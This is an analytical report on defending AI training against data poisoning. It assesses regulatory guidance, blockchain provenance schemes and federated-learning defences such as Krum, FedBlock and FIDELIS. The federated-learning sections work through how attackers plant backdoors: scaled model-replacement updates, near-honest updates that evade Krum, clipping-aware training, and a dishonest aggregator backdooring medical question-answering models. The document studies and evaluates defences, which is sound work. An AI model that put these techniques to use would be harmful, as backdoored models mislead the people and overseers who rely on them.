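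In guidance backed by agencies in eight countries, NCSC-NZ says organisations should not only check files but also require bills of materials from suppliers, test outside data on isolated machines before using it, and keep a register of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved. They should also retest models periodically and write security duties and audit rights into contracts. NCSC-NZ hopes that tracking every change to a dataset since its creation will reveal poisoned data early. That may work for later alterations, but not for poison that was there from the start. NCSC-NZ also says attackers are already poisoning training data, but doesn't name a case.

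Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The article doesn't prescribe signatures or any other particular tool, and which measures are appropriate depends on the risks.

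These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new start date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly meant to give companies technical standards before the rules apply, so that they know which measures to take.

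## Blockchain records of training data and models

Researchers and companies have repeatedly proposed using a blockchain in machine-learning pipelines, though neither the AI Act nor the NSA's guidance calls for one. Outsiders can catch the operator of a transparency log cheating. A blockchain divides the operator's job among many computers so that no single one can rewrite the record or refuse an entry. Many proponents also make the much bigger claim that a blockchain keeps poisoned data out of training.

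### How a blockchain works

A blockchain stores its entries in groups called blocks. Each block usually has a header containing a timestamp, a hash of the block's entries and the hash of the previous block's header, according to the NIST guide *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018).

Suppose block 1 contains the hash of a dataset, and blocks 2 and 3 contain later entries. If someone changes the dataset's hash in block 1, the hash of block 1 also changes and no longer matches the copy stored in block 2. Correcting that copy changes the hash of block 2 and breaks its link with block 3, so the forger has to rebuild every later block.

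A computer can rebuild three blocks in a fraction of a second, so the links alone offer little protection. The main protection comes from other people's computers, called nodes, which each keep a copy of the whole chain and check every new block. A forger has to get the other nodes to accept the forged version, and a consensus rule determines which version they accept.

Bitcoin uses proof of work. To publish a block, a node must find a number that gives the block's header a hash starting with enough zeros, and the only way to find one is trial and error. Yaga and colleagues illustrate this by appending numbers to the word "blockchain", counting up from 0, until the hash starts with six zeros, which happens at 10,730,895. Anyone can check that answer with a single hash. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. If two versions of the chain compete,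 nodes adopt the one with the most work in it. To rewrite an old block, an attacker must redo the work for that block and all later ones faster than everyone else adds new blocks, which generally takes more than half of the network's computing power.

Anyone can join a public chain such as Bitcoin. On a permissioned chain, an owner or a group of organisations decides who may publish blocks. Since the members know one another, they can choose who publishes next by a rule that takes less computation, such as taking turns. They can also agree to replace old blocks, so Yaga and colleagues call blockchains "tamper evident and tamper resistant" and reject the common description "immutable".

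Public chains can also change if most of their users agree. Some, including Ethereum, can run small programs called smart contracts. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in one such program to take about $50 million, and most of Ethereum's users moved to a new version of the chain that returned the money. A public chain also becomes easy to rewrite if most people abandon it, because an attacker then has few nodes to outpace. A record of a model's training data that must last for decades therefore needs a chain that people will keep using for that long.

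### What the proposals put on the chain

Datasets are too large to copy to every node, so most proposals keep them in ordinary storage and put only their hashes and a few other facts on the chain. Amin (2026), in *Blockchain-Based Trusted Data Sharing Framework for Secure and Auditable AI Model Training*, describes a typical design. A dataset of 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes stays in cloud storage or a shared file network, while 3 to 5 kilobytes go on a permissioned chain. These include the dataset's hash, its owner, a timestamp and the rules for using it. Before training, a program selects the datasets that pass two tests:

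D_verified = {dᵢ in D : H(dᵢ) = hᵢ and π(u, dᵢ) = 1}.

Here H(dᵢ) is the current hash of dataset dᵢ, hᵢ is the hash on the chain, and π(u, dᵢ) is 1 if user u has permission to use the dataset. A "verified" dataset is therefore one that hasn't changed since someone registered it and that the user is allowed to use, but neither test examines its contents.

A smart contract's permission test can refuse a request, but the data is on an ordinary server, whose administrator may still be able to read, copy or change it.

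*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), by the Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane, proposed a more detailed system called VAMP. They adapted it from AMP, a system for checking the origin of news photographs and videos. VAMP's signed manifests for datasets, programs and models work much like C2PA's. A large dataset can have a separate hash for each small batch of examples, so the training program can check the data as it reads it. VAMP then records each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger.

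The signature already shows whether anyone has changed the manifest. According to Stokes and colleagues, the ledger adds a record of the order in which manifests were published. A signer can backdate a manifest by changing their computer's clock, but the ledger shows which of two manifests arrived first. The paper acknowledges that a trusted timestamp service could do this too.

This ledger, which Stokes and colleagues call a blockchain, works much like a transparency log. It uses Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs on a group of machines with protected hardware, keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root. Microsoft now offers a CCF-based transparency log for software signatures, called Signing Transparency.

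### The argument for a blockchain

Amin concludes that with blockchain records, "only safe and verifiable data sets" can be used for training. *Blockchain-Assisted Assurance of Data Integrity in AI Model Training* (Saidi, Akhrif and El Bouzekri El Idrissi, 2025) credits the ledger with "guaranteeing provenance, input validity, and traceability". Stokes and colleagues write that if the hashes of the data, software and model are all verified, "the system's integrity is assured".

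Chainscore Labs, which sells blockchain development, says in *Why Your AI Model's Integrity Requires a Blockchain Ledger* that a blockchain is "the only system" that can provide an unalterable chain of custody for weights and training data. The same article compares its approach to Sigstore's transparency log, which isn't a blockchain.

These claims rest on the argument that because nobody can alter the record, any tampering will be visible, which will keep poisoned data out of training and therefore allow people to trust the model.

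The record on a large public chain is nearly impossible to alter. Amin, like Saidi and colleagues, proposes a permissioned chain, where the record is easier to alter because the members can rewrite it together. This is a minor weakness if the members have opposing interests, but a serious one if a single company runs all the nodes.

Tampering can be detected only by comparing the file with the blockchain record. Most of the face-dataset download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined did not check files against the published hashes, and storing the same hashes on a blockchain would not have changed that.

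The comparison also has to run on a machine that the attacker doesn't control. An intruder in a training cluster could make the checking program report a match, or let it check the right files and then train on others. The program that sends a model's hash to the chain has a similar weakness, and *Decentralized AI Infrastructure* (Sciammarelli, 2026) acknowledges that this program is a central point of failure. An attacker who took it over could register the hash of an altered model, which would then pass every later check.

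Recording training data on a blockchain does not keep poisoned data out. Like a signed manifest, an on-chain hash of a poisoned web crawl shows only that nobody has changed the crawl since it was registered. Nodes check that a new entry has the right format and a valid signature, but they can't check whether a caption describes its picture. Yaga and colleagues call this the oracle problem. A blockchain can store what a person or sensor reported, but it may have no way to determine whether the report was true.

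Outlook India's *Blockchain For AI Data Integrity* suggests requiring several parties to agree before the network accepts any data. This could help catch poisoned data if the parties reviewed it carefully, but they could do the same review without a blockchain. According to the article, bad data also stays on the record permanently once uploaded.

VAMP's claim to prevent poisoning is more reasonable if "poisoning" means only the attacks its designers describe, in which insiders alter a finished dataset or attackers change it in transit over a network. Signed hashes catch both if the user checks them, but they don't catch poison that was in the dataset before its creator signed it.

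A model trained on a clean, unaltered dataset may still be untrustworthy, because an attacker can tamper with the training code or the weights. Sciammarelli calls the hash method "blind" to whether the training was valid and suggests adding zero-knowledge proofs. These can show that training followed certain rules without revealing the data, but not that the data was clean.

The proposals are more convincing when they promise accountability. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a good record shows which models used it, as a bill of materials would, and which cryptographic key registered it. Linking that key to a person requires information from outside the blockchain. For web data, the key would belong to whoever collected the pages, not to the person who wrote the poisoned ones.

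### What a blockchain would have changed in known cases

The table applies this to cases from earlier sections. It assumes that the users, or their software, would have checked the hashes.

| Case | What an on-chain hash would have changed | What a signature or transparency log would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Split-view poisoning | Users would have rejected the replaced pictures, if the publisher had recorded hashes before the domains changed hands | The same, as would a plain list of hashes |
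| Frontrunning on Wikipedia | Nothing, because the false edit is already in the snapshot when someone hashes it | Nothing |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Users who required an entry from OpenAI would have rejected it | The same, for users who required OpenAI's signature |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Installers that required an entry from the developers would have refused both releases, unless the attackers had also stolen the key for making entries | The same, with the same exception |
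| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Nothing, because the hijacked release system would have registered the malware | Nothing, and the release did have a valid signature |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Nothing at the point of entry, because the malicious datasets were new uploads; afterwards, owners could have confirmed that their models were unchanged | The same |

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the compromised scanning job could probably also have read a key for writing to a blockchain, if the build had used one.

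A public record could still have helped in the October attack if somebody had been monitoring it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a tool that monitors Sigstore's log and notifies developers when someone signs a package in their name. An immediate alert might have shortened the attack. A similar tool could monitor a blockchain, but the consensus rule wouldn't make it any more useful.

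### What the proposals tested

The experiments mostly confirm that hashes detect altered data. Amin simulated a permissioned chain, registered up to 500 datasets, and altered a few of them afterwards. The paper reports a "verification accuracy" of 99% for 500 datasets, but this is the share that passed: 495 passed and five were flagged as altered. If those five were the only altered datasets, the system classified all 500 correctly. Amin acknowledges that near-perfect detection follows from the way hashing works and is not an experimental discovery.

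In the same simulation, 86 of the 1,000 requests were unauthorised, and the smart contract blocked all of them, as it was programmed to do. Amin rates the reliability of the resulting model as "high", compared with "medium" for ordinary training, but did not measure either. Amin leaves testing a model on clean and poisoned data to future work.

Sciammarelli used a real network, Sepolia, though it is only for testing Ethereum programs. Sciammarelli recorded the hash of a small credit-scoring model there, then changed one of the model's weights. The new hash didn't match, and looking up the old one and comparing them took less than 200 milliseconds. A hash stored in a text file would have revealed the same change. A blockchain would also stop an administrator from quietly replacing the stored hash, but the experiment didn't test this.

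Saidi and colleagues tested poisoned data, but their results are hard to interpret. Their blockchain was a list of blocks inside a Python program, with no consensus between separate computers. They generated 500 artificial examples and trained a small neural network to sort them into two classes. When they flipped 10% of the training labels, the network's accuracy was 56.6% without the blockchain and 60.7% with it.

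Accuracy also rose when there was no attack, from 61.75% to 65.25%. Recording a dataset's hash doesn't change the dataset, so it can't make a model learn better. The two set-ups probably differed in some other way, such as the networks' random starting weights. The gain of 4.1 percentage points under attack is only slightly larger than the unexplained 3.5 points without one, so it is weak evidence that the blockchain kept out the flipped labels. In any case, a hash could identify only labels flipped after the dataset was registered.

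None of these experiments involved a production pipeline. Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service on Microsoft's cloud, but their paper contains no attack experiments. The clearest production use of VAMP's underlying technology is Signing Transparency. Microsoft says users can look up entries there for services including its own attestation and key-storage services.

Blockchain projects for AI are also vulnerable to ordinary supply-chain attacks. In July 2024 thieves took about $8 million in tokens from users of Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI services. They had obtained the users' keys through a malicious version of Bittensor's Python package on PyPI. To limit the theft, the developers halted transactions on the network, which also showed how much control a few people had over a supposedly decentralised system.

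### Cost, speed, privacy and stolen keys

Public blockchains usually charge a fee for each entry. In *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, Hinds and Torres-Arias cite this as one reason Sigstore uses a transparency log instead. They wanted signing to be free for everyone, including students and unpaid volunteers, and fees tend to rise as a chain becomes more popular. Permissioned chains can avoid fees, but they need someone to control access, which undermines the claim that no one is in charge. Hinds and Torres-Arias add that many applications reach even public chains through servers run by a few companies.

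Developers can make the fee per hash negligible by combining a million hashes in a Merkle tree and putting only the root on the chain. Someone still has to store the tree and supply the proofs, which is most of what a log operator does.

Speed depends on the consensus rule. A Bitcoin user waits about ten minutes for a block, and usually for several more blocks after it, because a longer version of the chain can still replace the newest ones. CCF is much faster. In *AMP* (2020), it handled about 30,000 to 57,000 entries a second, with average delays of 80 to 248 milliseconds. The slowest responses came from seven machines split between the United States and Europe. AMP's designers expected at most a billion entries a day, or about 11,600 a second. The difference in speed matters for a system that records every access to its data, but a developer who registers one dataset a week can wait an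 hour.

Blockchains and public logs keep old entries, which creates a privacy problem. A hash hides the contents of a large dataset well, but not those of a short personal record. For example, if an entry is the hash of a patient's name and date of birth, someone can hash likely combinations until one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

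European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, advised organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles, as quoted in heise online's *Right to erasure*. The board published the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026.

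Keeping the data off the chain makes erasure easier, but not complete. When a publisher withdraws a manifest from AMP, the system deletes it from an ordinary database and adds a cancellation to the ledger, but the original ledger entry stays. A hospital that deletes one patient's scan changes the hash of the whole dataset, so it has to register a new version. If it recorded a separate hash for each scan, it can still check the remaining scans.

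Stolen keys are a danger in both blockchains and Sigstore. Yaga and colleagues warn that blockchain users generally can't undo an entry made with a stolen key, although they can add a correction. Blockchain users usually keep their keys for a long time, and Hinds and Torres-Arias estimate that a hardware device to protect a key can cost more than $100. Sigstore users avoid that expense because their keys are short-lived.

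### When a blockchain adds something

The case for a blockchain is strongest when several organisations need a shared record but don't trust any member or outsider to run it. Suppose four competing hospitals train a model together. A year later it starts missing tumours, and three of the hospitals blame the fourth for supplying badly labelled scans. The fourth says its labels were correct when supplied and that somebody must have changed them.

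If one of the accusers kept the only record, the fourth hospital would have reason to doubt it. If all four hospitals ran nodes on a permissioned chain, each would have its own copy of the hash the fourth hospital registered. A file that matches this hash must be the version the fourth hospital supplied. A radiologist would still have to decide whether the labels were right, but the hospitals could agree on which labels to examine.

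A dispute about who had a dataset first is harder to settle. An early entry proves that someone had the file, or at least its hash, by a certain time, but not that they created or owned it. *AMP* suggests that software could trust only the oldest manifest for a piece of content, but someone could copy a dataset and register it before its creator does.

The hospitals could get most of the same protection from a transparency log, with one hospital running it and the others acting as witnesses. Sigsum (2022), a project that develops such logs, explains that the witnesses' signatures prevent a dishonest operator from fooling users, even those who are offline. A witness does much less work than a full node because it doesn't have to store every entry or help decide which entries come next.

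Witnesses can't force the operator to accept an entry or keep the service running. According to Microsoft, a malicious operator of a CCF log could also restart it from an earlier point after a serious failure and drop the later entries. Users who had kept their receipts could prove that entries were missing, but only if they checked. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025) found the service well built overall, but noted that some of its guarantees depend on the hardware, on secrets within the system and on its users.

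If one member of a blockchain with independent nodes removes entries, the others still have them and can carry on without that member. This is an advantage over a log if the members expect someone to block entries or shut the record down. Consensus also helps when two entries conflict. If a company sells exclusive rights to the same dataset twice, the nodes can agree on which sale came first and reject the other, so neither buyer has to trust an operator to order the sales correctly.

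Few machine-learning pipelines need a blockchain to record their training data and models. A company that trains its own model already controls the data, the training and the release, so it has no need to share control of the record. Yaga and colleagues describe a flowchart by researchers at ETH Zurich for deciding whether to use a blockchain. Most of its paths lead to "no" and a few to "maybe".

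The two can also be combined. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a program that uses Ethereum as a witness for Sigstore's log. The log handles the signatures cheaply, and Ethereum makes it harder for the operator to show different versions to different people. The four hospitals could similarly put the root of their private record on a public chain at regular intervals. Without this, the record would protect the hospitals from one another, but it would not protect a patient who sued them if all four agreed to rewrite it.

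## Training shared among untrusted participants, with and without a blockchain

The four hospitals in the last section needed a shared record because none of them trusted the others to keep it. Training a model together adds another risk, because each hospital can change the model.

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send a server only the changes that training makes to the model's weights. Google introduced the method in 2017. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's phone keyboard Gboard, Apple's assistant Siri and a risk-prediction service from WeBank among the uses. The method appeals because private data, such as scans and typed messages, stays with the participants. But the server can't search data it never receives, so it can't apply the data filters described earlier.

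### How the server combines updates

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current weights G to n participants. Participant i trains on its own data, arrives at weights Lᵢ, and sends back the difference, Lᵢ − G. The server then computes

G(new) = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where η sets how far the model moves in each round. When η is 1, the server simply adds the average update. Real systems usually pick a random subset of participants for each round, and the standard method, federated averaging, gives more weight to participants with more data.

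*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average of participants' updates can withstand even one dishonest participant. An attacker who knows the other updates can submit one that moves the average to any value they like. In practice, the attacker can do nearly as well without knowing them.

### One participant replaces the model

In this example, ten participants, one of them an attacker, are training a model with η = 1. One weight is 2 in the shared model and 5 in the attacker's backdoored copy. Training is nearly finished, so the nine honest updates are close to zero. If the attacker sends the true difference, 3, the average update is 0.3 and the weight moves to 2.3. If the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and sends 30, the average is 3 and the weight becomes 5. Doing this for every weight replaces the whole shared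 model with the attacker's copy.

The trick is less exact early in training, when honest updates are still large. If each honest participant sent −0.5, the average would be (30 − 4.5) / 10 = 2.55, and the weight would end at 4.55.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, named this attack model replacement and tried it on two tasks. The first was classifying images, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. The second was predicting the next word, using a model trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, each counted as a participant. The attacker wanted this model to complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word.

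A single malicious participant in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the normal task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants kept training, and faded fastest if the attacker had planted it early. In the word-prediction task, an attacker who took part repeatedly needed to control only eight of the roughly 80,000 participants for a 50% success rate. Attackers who poisoned only their own data and then trained normally needed far more, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its introduction gives 400, while its results imply about 2,000.

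### Clipping, trimming and Krum

The simplest defence, norm clipping, limits the length of each update. The server picks a limit S and multiplies any update u by

min(1, S / ‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the update's length. With a limit of 1, the attacker's 30 shrinks to 1, and the weight moves by only 0.1.

A trimmed mean sorts the values that participants propose for each weight, drops a fixed share at both ends and averages the rest. If one of ten participants is an attacker who sends 30, dropping one value at each end removes it. If two attackers both send 30, one of those values remains and adds 3.75 to the average of the eight values left. The server's operator therefore has to guess in advance how many attackers there might be.

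Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one whole update and discards the others. (Computer scientists call arbitrary misbehaviour by part of a system a Byzantine fault, and Krum was a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire.) It assumes that at most f of the n participants are malicious, and works in three steps:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates that are nearest to it.
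2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. Adopt the update with the smallest total.

With five participants and f = 1, each update has two neighbours. Suppose four participants propose 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for one weight, and the attacker proposes 30.

| Proposed update | Two nearest others | Krum's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.05 |
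| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1,752 |

Krum, a rule for choosing among participants' updates, scores each update by its squared distances to the closest other updates and ignores the distant ones. If it counted them all, two attackers could work together. One would send a huge update that drags the average far from the honest updates. The other would send exactly that average, which Krum would choose because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

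The proof that Krum works requires n to be at least 2f + 3. It therefore covers three attackers among ten participants, but not even one among the four hospitals. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) requires only an honest majority, so it would tolerate four attackers among ten participants, or one among the four hospitals.

### Unusual participants and careful attackers

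These defences rely on honest updates resembling one another. The proof for Krum assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, but people use federated learning largely because participants' data differ. A children's hospital, or a phone owner who types in a rare language, will send updates that look like an attacker's. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced averaging with a median, their word predictor's accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

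The proof also requires honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the ideal step for the model. For ten participants and one attacker, an honest update's typical distance from the ideal step must be less than about a fifth of that step's length. As training nears its end, the ideal step shrinks towards zero, but honest updates still differ because participants' data differ. The guarantee therefore stops applying late in training, when model replacement works best.

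An attacker who knows the rule can also send an update close to the honest ones. In the five-participant example, an attacker who sends 0.22 instead of 30 gets the lowest total, 0.0068, so Krum adopts that update. A change from 0.2 to 0.22 in one weight is harmless, but a neural network has millions of weights, so an update can be close to the honest ones overall and still contain a backdoor. Krum doesn't average, so the attacker doesn't have to multiply the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, in a round with 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high chance of being chosen.

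Medians can fail in a similar way. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though the attackers are a minority. The paper also proves that attackers can make Krum move the model in the wrong direction by all sending a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed, although the proof assumes that they know every honest update.

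Clipping stops the simplest form of model replacement. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a way around it, in which attackers train the backdoored model under a constraint that keeps the update within the limit even after multiplication. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping together with random noise in rounds of 1,000 participants, and an attacker who controlled 50 of them could still plant backdoors for some phrases. Five of the ten phrases needed updates larger than the limit. Phrases with rare triggers and common endings needed smaller updates, so an attacker free to choose the phrase would pick one of those. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its normal task.

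An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. The server then can't run defences that compare individual updates, such as Krum or a trimmed mean, and it can't trace a bad update to its sender.

### What a blockchain can take over

The server can also attack the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a dishonest server that plants backdoors in question-answering models, including medical ones. The request "Can you suggest a clinic?" was used as a trigger, and the attack remained largely effective when patients worded the request differently. Clipping or Krum would not help here, because the server runs them.

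A blockchain can replace the server that averages participants' updates. Its nodes can each compute the average and agree on the result. They can also record every update, or its hash, so that an investigator can later see which account sent each one. No single operator can swap the model, as long as most of the nodes are honest and the program they run has no flaws.

But the nodes check only that the calculation is correct. In the example with ten participants, every node would correctly compute an average of 3 and agree that the new weight is 5. The record would show which account sent the 30, but on a chain that anyone can join, the attacker could open another account. Recording the updates where everyone can read them also gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

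An older way to avoid depending on one machine is to run the same program on several servers using established methods, as Blanchard and colleagues pointed out in 2017. This suits hospitals that can each run one server, but they still have the problem of recognising a poisoned update.

### A consensus rule that rewards accuracy

Some researchers have tried to make the consensus rule detect poisoned updates. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) tested one such rule, Proof of Federated Learning (PoFL). It divides the participants, or clients, into pools, each led by a node called a miner. Each pool trains its own model, and the miner whose model scores highest on a fixed set of test examples wins the round. The other miners check the score, and everyone continues from the winning model. Poison is expected to lower accuracy, so a clean pool should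 win.

KFC adds Krum. Each miner uses it, instead of averaging, to combine the updates in its pool.

The researchers used three sets of small pictures: handwritten digits from EMNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and photographs from CIFAR-10. Experiments on the first two used 200 clients and three miners, and those on CIFAR-10 used 100 clients and two miners. In one attack, malicious clients trained on wrong labels to ruin the model. In the other, they planted a backdoor that made the model give a chosen label to any picture containing a small square or cross.

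For comparison, the team ran an ordinary server with plain averaging, the same server with Krum or a 10% trimmed mean, and blockchains that used proof of work or proof of stake. Proof of stake chooses who adds the next block based on how many tokens each node holds. The team reports the two blockchains together because the chosen miner simply averages the updates in both.

The table gives the backdoor's success rate in the last round for digits, clothing and photographs, in that order. With ten classes, a model without a backdoor scores about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures already belong to the attacker's target class.

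| System | Blockchain? | One attacker in the round | As many attackers as miners, one per pool if there are pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, plain average | No | 99.9%, 99.5%, 96.7% | 99.9%, 99.9%, 96.7% |
| Proof of work or stake, plain average | Yes | 99.9%, 99.6%, 97.0% | 100%, 99.9%, 99.2% |
| PoFL | Yes | 9.8%, 8.7%, 11.6% | 100%, 81.9%, 85.3% |
| KFC | Yes | 9.6%, 8.1%, 9.6% | 9.6%, 8.1%, 9.6% |
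| Server with Krum | No | 9.7%, 8.9%, 8.6% | 9.6%, 7.3%, 6.7% |
| Server with trimmed mean | No | 99.9%, 99.9%, 8.7% | 9.9%, 30.4%, 8.2% |

The second row gives the clearest evidence of what a blockchain does by itself. Replacing the server with proof of work or proof of stake made no difference to the backdoor. PoFL blocked the backdoor while at least one pool was clean and failed when every pool had an attacker. KFC then blocked it in every test, but so did Krum on an ordinary server.

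The label attack gave similar results. With one attacker, accuracy on digits fell to 10% under proof of work or proof of stake, no better than guessing, but stayed at 99% under PoFL. With an attacker in every pool, accuracy on photographs fell to 56% under PoFL, compared with 88.5% under KFC and 88.8% under Krum without a blockchain.

García-Márquez and colleagues conclude that KFC outperforms Krum. In the backdoor tests, KFC's accuracy on normal pictures was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher. That gain might come from choosing the best of several pools, or it might be chance. A server without a blockchain could also divide clients into pools, test each pool's model and keep the best. The study didn't compare KFC with such a server, so it can't show that the gain came from the blockchain.

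Some of the paper's exact figures are hard to trust. A second table gives PoFL's backdoor rate on clothing as 99.8% instead of 81.9%. On digits, the trimmed mean stopped the backdoor when there were three attackers but not when there was one, although more attackers would normally be harder to stop. The overall pattern is still clear despite these problems.

The paper also says that KFC defends against "any configuration" of these attacks, but the hardest test had one attacker per pool, exactly the number that its Krum setting allowed for. The researchers acknowledge that stealthier backdoors might be more effective. A "compromised" miner in this study is an honest miner with a malicious client in its pool. The tests never included a dishonest miner, the kind of attacker that replacing the server is supposed to stop.

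### Why the most accurate model can have a backdoor

PoFL relies on the idea that learning a backdoor interferes with learning the normal task. It may, but the test pictures don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor worsens the attacker's test results only if it also causes mistakes on normal pictures. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors caused almost no such mistakes.

The results of García-Márquez and colleagues include a counterexample. On clothing pictures with one attacker, the trimmed mean produced the most accurate model, at 90.6% against 89.6% for PoFL's winner, and that model's backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered pictures. The two models didn't compete in the same run, but a rule that picks the more accurate of the two would have picked the backdoored one.

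Small differences in accuracy are also partly due to chance. The test set used to pick the winning clothing model had 2,000 pictures, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A backdoor that lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point would often go unpenalized. Every miner also needs the test pictures to check the others' scores, so a dishonest miner could win by training on them.

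### FedBlock and its verifiers

*FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the server with a smart contract. Its experiments show that attacks can still affect the system as a whole, although the paper says of the blockchain that "it is unaffected by any attack" because many independent computers run it by majority.

Programs called verifiers detect poisoned updates on ordinary computers, outside the contract, and send it their scores. They examine how training changed the last layer of each client's model, since attackers with the same goal tend to change it in similar ways. One filter measures how closely a client's change follows the average direction, and another divides the clients into two clusters. A client that both filters flag gets a score of 0, a client that neither flags gets 1, and the rest get ½. The contract averages all the scores a client has ever received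 into a trust score, which it uses to weight the client's updates.

In the tests, a quarter of the clients were malicious, and 15 verifiers each checked seven of the 30 clients in a round. On CIFAR-10, the basic attack's backdoor worked on 1% of images containing the trigger. When some verifiers reversed their scores, the blockchain recorded and used the false scores. The backdoor's success rate rose to 58% when 10% of the verifiers did this, and to 77% when 30% did.

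Nguyen and colleagues found that accepting only clients with a trust score above ½ as verifiers brought the backdoor's success rate back down to 0.5%. This defence depends on accurate trust scores, but the scores change slowly. A client that passes 19 checks and then fails one still has a score of 0.95, so its poisoned update gets almost full weight, and model replacement needs only one round. Li and colleagues describe attackers who build a reputation by behaving well, attack, and then behave well again. FedBlock's reported tests don't include such an attacker.

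A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that nobody can secretly alter the averaging if most nodes are honest and the contract is correct. But contracts can have flaws, as the 2016 theft on Ethereum showed, and Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built FedBlock on a real blockchain.

FedBlock's detection would work on an ordinary server. The paper compares FedBlock with FedGrad, a server-based defence that also inspects the last layer. On CIFAR-10, backdoors worked on 1.0% to 2.8% of triggered pictures with FedGrad and 1.0% to 3.6% with FedBlock. Both caught all the malicious clients. FedBlock wrongly flagged 19% to 26% of honest clients, compared with 33% for FedGrad, and finished each round at least three times faster because its verifiers worked in parallel. A company could also spread FedGrad's checks over several of its own machines to run them in parallel.

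### FIDELIS and its judge

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) uses a "judge model" for detection instead of verifiers with their own scores. Each client trains the original model on a public dataset and records 45 statistics about how the training changes it. The client then uses these statistics to build an isolation forest, a standard tool for flagging unusual data points. The clients vote in secret on whose forest to use, run every update through the chosen forest, and accept an update if more than half of the clients approve it.

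The judge could run unchanged on a server. With voting, clients don't have to trust a server to run the judge honestly, but a round with 150 clients takes 22,500 checks instead of 150. Every client can also see every other client's update.

The tests used pictures of cats and dogs, and malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats until 35% of their data was wrong. In the later stages of training, the judge usually caught 95% to 100% of the malicious updates. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious updates it caught with the share of flagged updates that were malicious, was mostly 70% to 75%. These figures imply that more than four in ten flagged updates came from honest clients.

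The shared model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% of the clients malicious, but Carney and colleagues don't report results without the judge. The model might have done well anyway, because it had already learned to recognise objects before the experiment and only about 12% of all the labels were wrong at the 35% level. Carney and colleagues also assume that malicious clients follow the training procedure and change only their labels, which excludes model replacement. The tests included no backdoors.

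### A large model trained on a live blockchain

Most of these systems are simulations, but Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights that strangers trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors could join or leave the training. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B.

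The run used Bittensor, the blockchain network hit by the token theft of 2024. Here too, detection happens off the chain. A program called a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model then predicts a small sample of text better. It also checks whether the update helps more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which exposes participants who copy others' work. The system then scales the accepted updates relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate by sending a very large one. The updates are stored in Cloudflare's ordinary cloud storage, partly so that the validator can check them without writing to the blockchain.

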